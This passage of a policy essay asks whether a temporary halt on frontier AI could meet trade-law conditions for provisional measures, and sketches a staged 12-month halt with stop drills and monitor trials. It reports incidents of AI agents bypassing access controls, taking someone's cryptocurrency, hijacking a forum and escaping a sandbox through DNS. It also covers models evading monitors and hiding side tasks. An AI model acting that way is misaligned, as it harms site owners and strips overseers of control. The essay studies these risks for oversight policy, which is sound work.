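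A greater problem is that the tests become less useful over time. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's benchmark for notable ability on both long virology tasks. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work. If models become too capable for the automated tests to measure, and a few experts can no longer judge the plans reliably, the evidence could become insufficient.

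### What anyone can estimate about loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people can regain control only with great effort or loss, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a broad attempt to summarize the evidence on this and other dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

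According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's experts concluded that loss of control could occur if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They thought current systems might show early signs of this. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter.

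Developers can measure some of what would contribute to a loss of control. Anthropic monitored how its staff used Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic can also test how well a model completes a secret side task without a monitor noticing, but it cannot directly measure whether a more capable model would use such abilities against its developers.

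Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines evidence of this kind into an overall judgment. The company thinks its models are unlikely to have a strong ability to act covertly, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without anyone having noticed, where "misaligned" means acting in ways their developers did not intend. It rates the resulting risk of catastrophe as low.

Expert probability estimates do not solve the problem. Before the biology trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. In fact, 6.6% completed them without models and 5.2% with them. If forecasts about eight weeks of laboratory work can be this wrong, estimates for an event that has never happened deserve even less confidence.

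A survey's answer options may also be too coarse to measure a risk. In early 2026 Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It used the answers to judge whether the model might dangerously speed up research, including research on AI itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.

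### Too little evidence, poor evidence or a disagreement

A government could argue that there is very little evidence on loss of control, or that there is plenty but it is unreliable. The government's critics could answer that experts can assess the risk and merely disagree in their assessments.

One argument for "very little evidence" is that nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control, so there is no record from which to calculate how often one might happen. Studies of today's models may also reveal little about the next ones. Anthropic itself says that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a subject that needs research, which suggests that the methods are unfinished.

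A government would do better to argue that the evidence on frontier AI risk is unreliable than that there is almost none. Most of it comes from companies assessing their own products, and a model may recognize a test and behave better during it. A claim that there is almost no evidence would be hard to square with Anthropic's August report, which is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

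Changes in Anthropic's risk ratings give this argument some support. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating was still "very low" in February 2026 and rose to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, so a few incidents were enough to change a rating that rested on a long chain of argument.

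Someone who thinks the experts merely disagree would draw the opposite conclusion. On this view, Anthropic assessed the risk and revised its assessment when new facts emerged, which is how risk assessment should work. An assessment can be qualitative, so "low" is an acceptable answer. A government that trusts more worried experts can rely on their assessment instead.

METR's review also supports this view. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, thought Anthropic's evidence did not adequately show that the risk from automated research was very low. But it still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without signs of trouble. So even when one developer's evidence is weak, the evidence as a whole can allow an assessment.

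Sceptics of precaution have a further reason to prefer this answer. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, excuse protectionism and stifle innovation, and recommends regulating specific uses of AI case by case. On this view, a general halt justified by expert disagreement could last indefinitely, because experts will probably never all agree. Japan's defeat over fire blight shows that this concern carries weight in trade law.

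However, the same paper argues that risk-management methods designed for earlier kinds of AI do not suit large language models. If that is true, there is also reason to doubt that the usual methods can produce an adequate assessment. This is close to the argument of the toxicologist in the earlier example, that the existing studies cannot support any estimate.

The answer depends on which models the government wants to restrict. For models that people have used for months, and whose developer has published detailed tests, the experts seem to disagree about a risk they can assess. For a much more capable model that does not exist yet, or one whose developer publishes little, the available evidence is a poor guide to the risk. A restriction on the next generation therefore has a stronger claim to meet the first condition than one on models already in use.

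Dear Hueman's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Capabilities Outpacing Safeguards* describes the Report's "evidence dilemma", in which the technology has moved on by the time researchers have gathered evidence. A government should not use this dilemma as a permanent excuse. If it relies on the dilemma, it should have to identify what it cannot tell from current models about the next ones, such as whether the next models can detect that they are being tested.

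### Likelihood or potential for harm

These answers depend on which definition of a risk assessment the government borrows. The definition for pests requires an evaluation of the likelihood of harm, while the one for food requires an evaluation only of the potential for harm.

For biological misuse, the evidence looks sufficient under the food definition. The trial and Anthropic's tests examine what a model could help someone do. They provide little evidence on how many people would want to make a weapon, whether they could obtain the materials, or how often they would succeed. An assessor who had to evaluate the likelihood of an attack would need that evidence, and might reasonably conclude that what exists is insufficient.

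The difference is even greater for loss of control. An assessor could probably describe the potential for harm from what developers know about covert abilities and from actual cases of disobedience. The assessment would have to be specific, unlike the European studies in the first hormones case. But the experts disagree most about likelihood, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

The more demanding definition makes the first condition easier to meet, as it does with pests and food. A government that borrowed the food definition could still base an ordinary restriction on its assessment.

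There is an argument for each definition. Prévost thought the drafters required less where human health was more likely to be at stake, and an AI catastrophe would threaten human lives. But the pest definition also requires assessors to compare the risk under different measures. That would be very useful for AI, because a halt, a filter and a ban on internet access would each leave a different amount of risk.

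For a temporary restriction on future models, the pest definition seems better. It matches what the experts disagree about and keeps the government under a duty to look for answers. The government should announce its choice of definition in advance and apply it consistently. Otherwise it could call the evidence insufficient because nobody knows the likelihood of harm, then defend a permanent ban by citing the potential for harm.

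### What information a government could act on

For the second condition, the most useful information on loss of control comes from incidents involving agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed 19 such incidents by 16 October 2026. The earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

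In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The site blocked its first request, so the agent bypassed the access controls. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical, but the agent went ahead. In another case, a model under test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used the money to finish its task. That happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

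The list is probably incomplete. Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). By 26 September, the company had warned more than 100 organizations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

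The second condition requires only a sign that a risk may exist. These incidents provide one, because agents bypassed access controls and their developer failed to notice for months. A sceptic could argue that the agents were trying too hard to complete their assignments, which is very different from an AI system escaping human control. Anthropic noticed something similar in its own monitoring, where Mythos 5.1 seemed to be pursuing the user's task and not a goal of its own. That is a good reason not to treat the incidents as proof that a catastrophe is likely.

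A government could cite developers' tests and some actual cases as evidence of the risk of biological misuse. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company blocked them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The government could also point out that safeguards can fail, since Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months.

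Other governments' measures provide weaker support. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5 returned in July. Export controls can also serve commercial or diplomatic aims, so another government could rely on the directive only as far as it could show what US officials knew about the danger.

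Anthropic also has to comply with California's frontier AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its compliance framework sets out how it assesses and reduces serious risks. Such rules are a better precedent for compulsory testing than for a halt.

### Which restrictions fit the information

A rule that kept models off the live internet during training and testing would fit OpenAI's incidents well, because it would remove the access that agents misused. OpenAI has already adopted this restriction. The company also improved how it grades its models' behavior and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks that automated graders may have rewarded successful cheating by mistake. If he is right, a government could reasonably require better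 checks on those graders.

These incidents support a ban on releasing or importing models less well. At least some of them involved models OpenAI was still testing, so a ban on release would not have stopped those. An import ban would not protect a country's websites from agents abroad. A government that relied on these incidents would do better to regulate how developers train and test models on its own territory.

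For biological misuse, the closest fit is a restriction on dangerous uses. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions: Fable, which is public and has strong biology safeguards, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is open only to approved organizations. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the number of biology requests it blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that people could use to cause harm.

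A government that wanted to ban the whole model would need a reason to think filters were inadequate. Anthropic's failure to run them on contractors' chats is one, though it might justify only independent inspections. The argument for a ban is stronger for models that people can download, because users may be able to remove the safeguards.

A temporary halt on training more capable models would instead need evidence that the danger grows with capability, and that evidence is mixed. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected and at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. But in an automated audit of misaligned behavior, it did better than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and only slightly worse than Claude Opus 5.

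That probably gives a government enough information to restrict models that are much better at hiding their actions, at least until developers can monitor them. It is less clear that this information supports halting every model above a certain size, because a model's size does not show whether it can evade a monitor. To defend the broader halt, the government would have to explain why nobody could identify the dangerous ability before training ended.

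A ban based only on a developer's nationality has no link to this evidence. The incidents and tests concern what particular models did or could do, and the best-documented ones come from American companies.

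## Whether a temporary frontier AI restriction could meet the duties to research and review

A government that halts some AI work on the basis of good information would still have to meet the third and fourth conditions of Article 5.7, by seeking the evidence it lacks and reviewing the halt within a reasonable time. The people who have proposed or imposed AI halts so far were not writing for a trade panel, so their halts understandably miss its requirements. Those gaps show what a government would have to add.

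### The pause letter and the superintelligence statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium.

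A government that had copied the letter into law would have struggled to meet either duty. The signatories warned that nobody, not even the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the newest models, but that concern is too broad for a study to resolve. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which would set rules rather than produce findings about the risk. They also asked for public funding of safety research, but as a lasting policy rather than as work to finish during the pause. They called for a pause of "at least six months" without specifying what to check at the end of it or what result would justify extending it.

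The same institute organized a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Unlike the letter, the statement specifies what would end the prohibition, but it doesn't identify gaps in the evidence, require research or set a review date.

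The conditions for ending the ban, scientific consensus and public buy-in, also fit Article 5.7 badly. The article stops applying once the evidence allows an adequate risk assessment, which can happen while scientists still disagree. A measure that ends only on consensus could therefore outlast its justification by years, and a few respected dissenters could prolong it indefinitely. Public buy-in fits even less well, since the panel in the Fukushima dispute did not accept public concern as pertinent information.

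Supporters of the statement can reply that a mistake with superintelligence might be irreversible, so the standard of proof should be very high. That is a fair argument about the level of protection, but a very high standard does not require consensus. A government could ask 20 independent assessors every six months whether a specified set of tests shows adequate control, and end the ban when 16 of them agree. This standard would still be strict, but a review could find that developers had met it. Whether the public wants superintelligence is a separate question, which a legislature can decide without treating it as a gap in the evidence.

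### OpenAI's halt of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to the live internet. The model found that it could still reach the service that turns domain names into network addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot (Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*). OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. A person stopped it about two and a half hours after the alert.

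Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Neither duty applied, because the company halted its own work, but its conditions for restarting are still useful because a government could have imposed similar ones.

Before the run, OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument for why the experiment could safely go ahead. In it, OpenAI assumed that the sandbox kept the model offline and that the monitor would notice if the model got out anyway. OpenAI reported that the first assumption was false. The second held for this run, but when OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. The monitor had sometimes classed requests that returned nothing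 useful as failures to reach the internet at all.

OpenAI said it would verify that it had closed the route and would do more red-teaming, in which people or models try to get around the safeguards. This work would probably satisfy the third condition, because it would test the assumptions that had failed. OpenAI was vaguer about why the run had continued after the alert, saying only that it was addressing these "operational gaps".

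On 23 October, OpenAI announced that training had resumed. By then it had tightened its security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is faster than the previous two and a half hours, but someone still has to give the order, and confusion about whether to stop the run caused part of the delay in September.

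The halt did not explain why the model escaped even though OpenAI's training process already penalized this kind of escape. OpenAI began a fresh run instead of continuing to train that model. Better containment would limit the harm such a model could do, but it would not explain why the penalty failed. A government worried about loss of control would have to list that unexplained failure among the gaps in its evidence, and researchers would probably need much longer to explain it than OpenAI took to tighten its containment. The government could still let training restart inside stronger containment in the meantime.

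There was also no outside check on the restart. Others cannot test OpenAI's confidence, and Zinner asks whether auditors should examine the evidence before a laboratory resumes. The fourth condition would require the government to review its own measure, so it could not simply accept the company's word. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the halt, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Still, a regulator that received such documents before each restart would have much of the material for a review.

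### Bills in the US Congress

None of the main frontier AI bills in the United States would itself impose a temporary halt, but they would affect how easily the government could meet the duties to research and review that come with one.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and conduct ongoing risk assessments, under rules that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This would help meet the third condition, because the government would regularly receive information whether or not a restriction was in place.

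A second House bill from the same week would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The duties to research and review would apply to each order made under the bill, since the power restricts nothing until someone uses it. Congress could write these duties into the bill by requiring every order to state what the government does not know, how it will find out and when it will reconsider.

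In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). This threshold is much higher than Article 5.7's, which requires only a sign of a possible risk. A government that could prove an imminent risk would probably have enough evidence for a risk assessment, so a blocking order would be more like an ordinary measure under Article 5.1 than a provisional one.

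The government would also have to convince a federal court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft bill does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

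Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would periodically examine each laboratory and its models, and would report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. These examinations would produce new information, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

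The lack of a power to set standards would particularly hamper reviews, because officials who learned that a test missed an important danger could not add that danger to the standard without a new act of Congress. Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The executive branch has already acted without these bills. Its export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend access to two models, and one of them returned in July. That quick return would not be enough to meet the fourth condition, because it would count as the result of a review only if officials had considered new information about the danger.

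### Limits that end at a milestone

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal that comes closer to Article 5.7 because the restriction would depend on the state of knowledge. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. But Pachocki did not say what the milestone would be or who would decide whether developers had reached it.

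He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It describes the model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. At each step in a text, the model gives a probability to the word or part of a word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is the same measure in another form:

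perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of steps and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer at step i. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two of Anthropic's concerns about such a limit. It would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models.

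Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability without changing a model's pretraining loss. Lorica compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Their losses were roughly the same, so a limit on loss would have treated them the same way.

Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that can never produce the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look very weak. An auditor would notice this trick, but there are probably subtler versions. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because developers and auditors could improve the standard over time.

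A limit on computing power has a similar weakness. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A halt that applied only above that amount would not have covered them.

A government would do better to test what a model can do once its training is complete. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the government would have to keep improving its tests while the halt was in force.

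### A 12-month halt that could meet both duties

Suppose a government laboratory scores AI models on a set of long, difficult tasks. The best model on the market scores 96, and developers are training stronger ones. On 1 January, the government imposes a 12-month ban on training or releasing any model that scores above 100. Developers must test each model every week during training and stop training it when it reaches 100.

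The government bases the halt on incidents in which AI agents bypassed access controls. It does not claim that the evidence is insufficient for weaker models, which people have used for months. On the same day, it publishes a research plan and sets aside $120 million to carry out the research.

| What the government does not know | Study | Cost | Results due | Result that would relax the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
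| Whether operators can stop a run that gets out of its sandbox | 60 unannounced stop drills in developers' data centers, and attacks on the sandboxes by an outside team | $10 million | Month 3 | Every drill succeeds within five minutes, and the team finds no way out |
| Whether a monitor can catch a model that hides its actions | 300 trials with the most capable permitted model, which researchers have trained to do a forbidden task secretly | $30 million | Month 7 | The monitor catches all 300 |
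| Whether more capable models break rules more often | Five models with scores from 60 to 95, each given 2,000 tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule | $80 million | Month 11 | Rule-breaking does not rise with the score |

The government would relax the halt in stages, depending on the results. If the stop drills went well and the sandboxes withstood attack, developers could train models above 100 for research, under license and in sealed facilities. If the monitor also worked, their staff could start using these models. The government would allow public release only if it was also satisfied about rule-breaking.

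The number of trials needed depends on how much risk the government will accept. If one stop in 20 failed on average, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. A monitor that missed 1% of hidden tasks would have about a 4.9% chance of catching all 300. Perfect results would give the government roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of stops fail and that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of hidden tasks. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a miss.

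At the month 4 review, the government learns that 57 of the 60 drills succeeded. In the other three, staff spent more than an hour working out who could order a stop. The government keeps the whole halt in place, requires each developer to name a person with that authority, and orders new drills.

By month 8, all 60 new drills have succeeded, the outside team has found no way out, and the monitor has caught all 300 hidden tasks. The government now allows licensed training and use by staff. Because the trials used a model scoring below 100, and the monitor may fail on a better one, the government requires developers to repeat the trials each time a new model gains another two points.

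At month 12, the government has the number of times each of the five models broke a rule, from the least capable to the most capable. Its decision depends on the pattern:

- If the numbers are 10, 8, 12, 9 and 11, there is no sign that rule-breaking grows with capability. The government ends the ban on release.
- If they are 8, 10, 18, 32 and 60, rule-breaking rises steadily. There may now be enough evidence for a risk assessment. The government should carry one out and, if the results support it, replace the halt with an ordinary restriction.
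- If they are 4, 38, 8, 50 and 14, the differences are too large to be chance, but they don't follow capability. Something else matters, perhaps how each developer rewarded its model during training. The government can renew the ban on release for another six months, with a new study of that question.

The plan is more detailed than Article 5.7 requires, but the detail would make it easy for the government to show a panel, or a court applying the same test, that it had tried to learn about the risk and acted on what it learned.

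### How the same halt could fail

Suppose the government spends the $120 million on better ways to measure which models score above 100. It would collect a lot of data on which models the halt covers but none on whether they are dangerous, so the halt would fail the third condition however good the measurements were. Japan made the same mistake when it kept testing fumigation on one variety of fruit after another without asking whether variety mattered.

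The restriction would also fail if the government told developers they could resume once they proved their models safe, but did not explain what proof it would accept. Developers might spend months on evidence that officials then rejected as irrelevant. The United States lost to Argentina partly because it had not identified what information was missing.

The halt would fail the fourth condition if the government did all the right research but neglected the review. Suppose that by month 7 it has good results from the stop drills and the monitor trials. Officials postpone the month 8 meeting to wait for the numbers on rule-breaking. Those numbers are irregular, so the officials postpone again, and by month 20 they have made no decision. A government has to review its measure with the information it has, and this government's own research would make its failure to do so easy to prove.

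A government can also hold every meeting on time and still fail the duty to review. If officials extend the halt at months 4, 8 and 12 because "concerns remain", without discussing the studies, they have not reviewed the measure in the light of new information. Setting the first review for month 36 would fail more obviously, since the stop drills take only three months.

### When a halt stops the research it needs

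Critics of a pause can argue that researchers learn about frontier models mainly by building and using them. If so, a pause would help keep the evidence insufficient, and the government would be justifying the restriction with a lack of evidence it had partly caused.

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a halt does not have to work this way. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run. In the meantime, it trained smaller models and ran evaluations to see how they behaved and check its safeguards. When it moved the paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

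But some research was delayed. In August, many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's most capable upcoming model, were still waiting for the company to move them to the new systems. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. A government that ordered an industry-wide halt should expect similar delays and decide in advance which studies to protect.

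Smaller models also cannot answer every question about larger ones, because some abilities may appear suddenly. Plant health agencies have a similar problem with pests that have not yet reached their country. They can let scientists keep the pests in a sealed laboratory, so that an import ban does not prevent research. The licensed training in the worked example serves the same purpose. But licensing such a run before anyone had tested the containment would be reckless, so the plan puts the stop drills first.

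A halt also removes the evidence that comes from public use. When METR judged one of Anthropic's models to be low-risk, it relied partly on months of use without signs of trouble. A government could preserve some of this evidence by letting a limited number of approved organizations use the model, as Anthropic already does with Mythos. These users would not find everything that millions of people would, but they could report problems while the harm was still small.

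A halt might also produce more safety research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates that his company puts 10 to 20% of its effort into design and 80% into verification, while AI laboratories do roughly the reverse. If developers could resume only when certain studies were complete, they would have a strong commercial reason to pay for those studies. They would also have a reason to want favorable results, so the government should have someone else run the decisive tests.

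### Information that companies keep secret

Some of the missing information already exists inside the companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with much better access than outsiders usually get. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

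It is reasonable to worry that publishing detailed evidence might increase the risk that a halt was meant to reduce. A government can avoid this by requiring companies to hand over the evidence and keeping it confidential. If it has this power but relies only on published reports, it would struggle to argue that it made its best efforts to fill the gaps in the evidence.

Secret evidence makes the review harder for outsiders to check. The government could do as METR did and publish a table of the important evidence it can and cannot discuss. A court could then privately examine the evidence that was withheld.

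Even with full access, however, a government might be unable to assess the risk. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. In that case, the government should next commission a study that could distinguish between the interpretations, because more documents of the same kind would probably leave it just as unsure.

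Anthropic has proposed a more regular supply of information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In the worked example, the oversight figures would be the most useful, because they would show whether a monitor that passed the trials also worked in daily use.

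### Fast progress and slow questions

The reasonable period for reviewing an AI halt seems to need to be short because AI changes quickly and evidence soon goes out of date. Larsen and colleagues, for example, see a remarkable acceleration over the past year in OpenAI's loss data. But some of the most important questions are hard to answer, which seems to justify a longer period, since the Appellate Body treated the difficulty of getting information as a reason to allow more time.

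The government can resolve most of this conflict by scheduling reviews independently of when studies end. In the worked example, the study of rule-breaking takes 11 months, but the government holds its first reviews at months 4 and 8. At those reviews, it can act on the quicker studies and consider whether a new model or incident has changed the situation. It can also call an extra review if something important happens between the planned ones.

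Nobody can say when researchers will be able to answer other questions, such as whether a model far more capable than today's would try to deceive its developers. A government that waited for such an answer might renew its halt indefinitely.

A government could instead ask whether a monitor would catch such a model if it tried to deceive people. Researchers can start testing this now by training existing models to hide their actions, as in the 300 trials. The results would not show how likely deception is, and a future model might hide its actions better than one trained to do so. But a government could perhaps accept not knowing how often models will try to deceive people if it has good evidence that they would fail.

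### Ending the halt in steps

Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He prefers pacing, in which a government adjusts the speed of development to what its institutions can handle, but he says nobody yet knows how this would work in practice.

A halt on training could make the situation worse by creating what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. During the halt, developers can keep discovering better methods that they are not yet allowed to use, then apply them all at once when it ends. Someone could also steal the methods before then and give them to a developer that ignores the halt.

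The size of the jump depends on how much research continues during the halt. Suppose that, without the halt in the worked example, the best model would have gained two points a month, rising from 96 to 120 in a year. During the halt, researchers find new methods at half the usual speed. If the government kept the full halt for 12 months and then lifted it completely, developers could train a model that scores 108, still well below 120, so the halt would have gained some time. Larsen and colleagues likewise argue that an overhang does more harm than good only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

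But raising the limit from 100 to 108 all at once could allow models too capable for the monitors, which researchers would have tested only on weaker models. A government could avoid this by raising the limit two points at a time and repeating the monitor trials before each increase. If the monitors missed several hidden tasks at 104, the limit would stay there until someone had improved the monitors.
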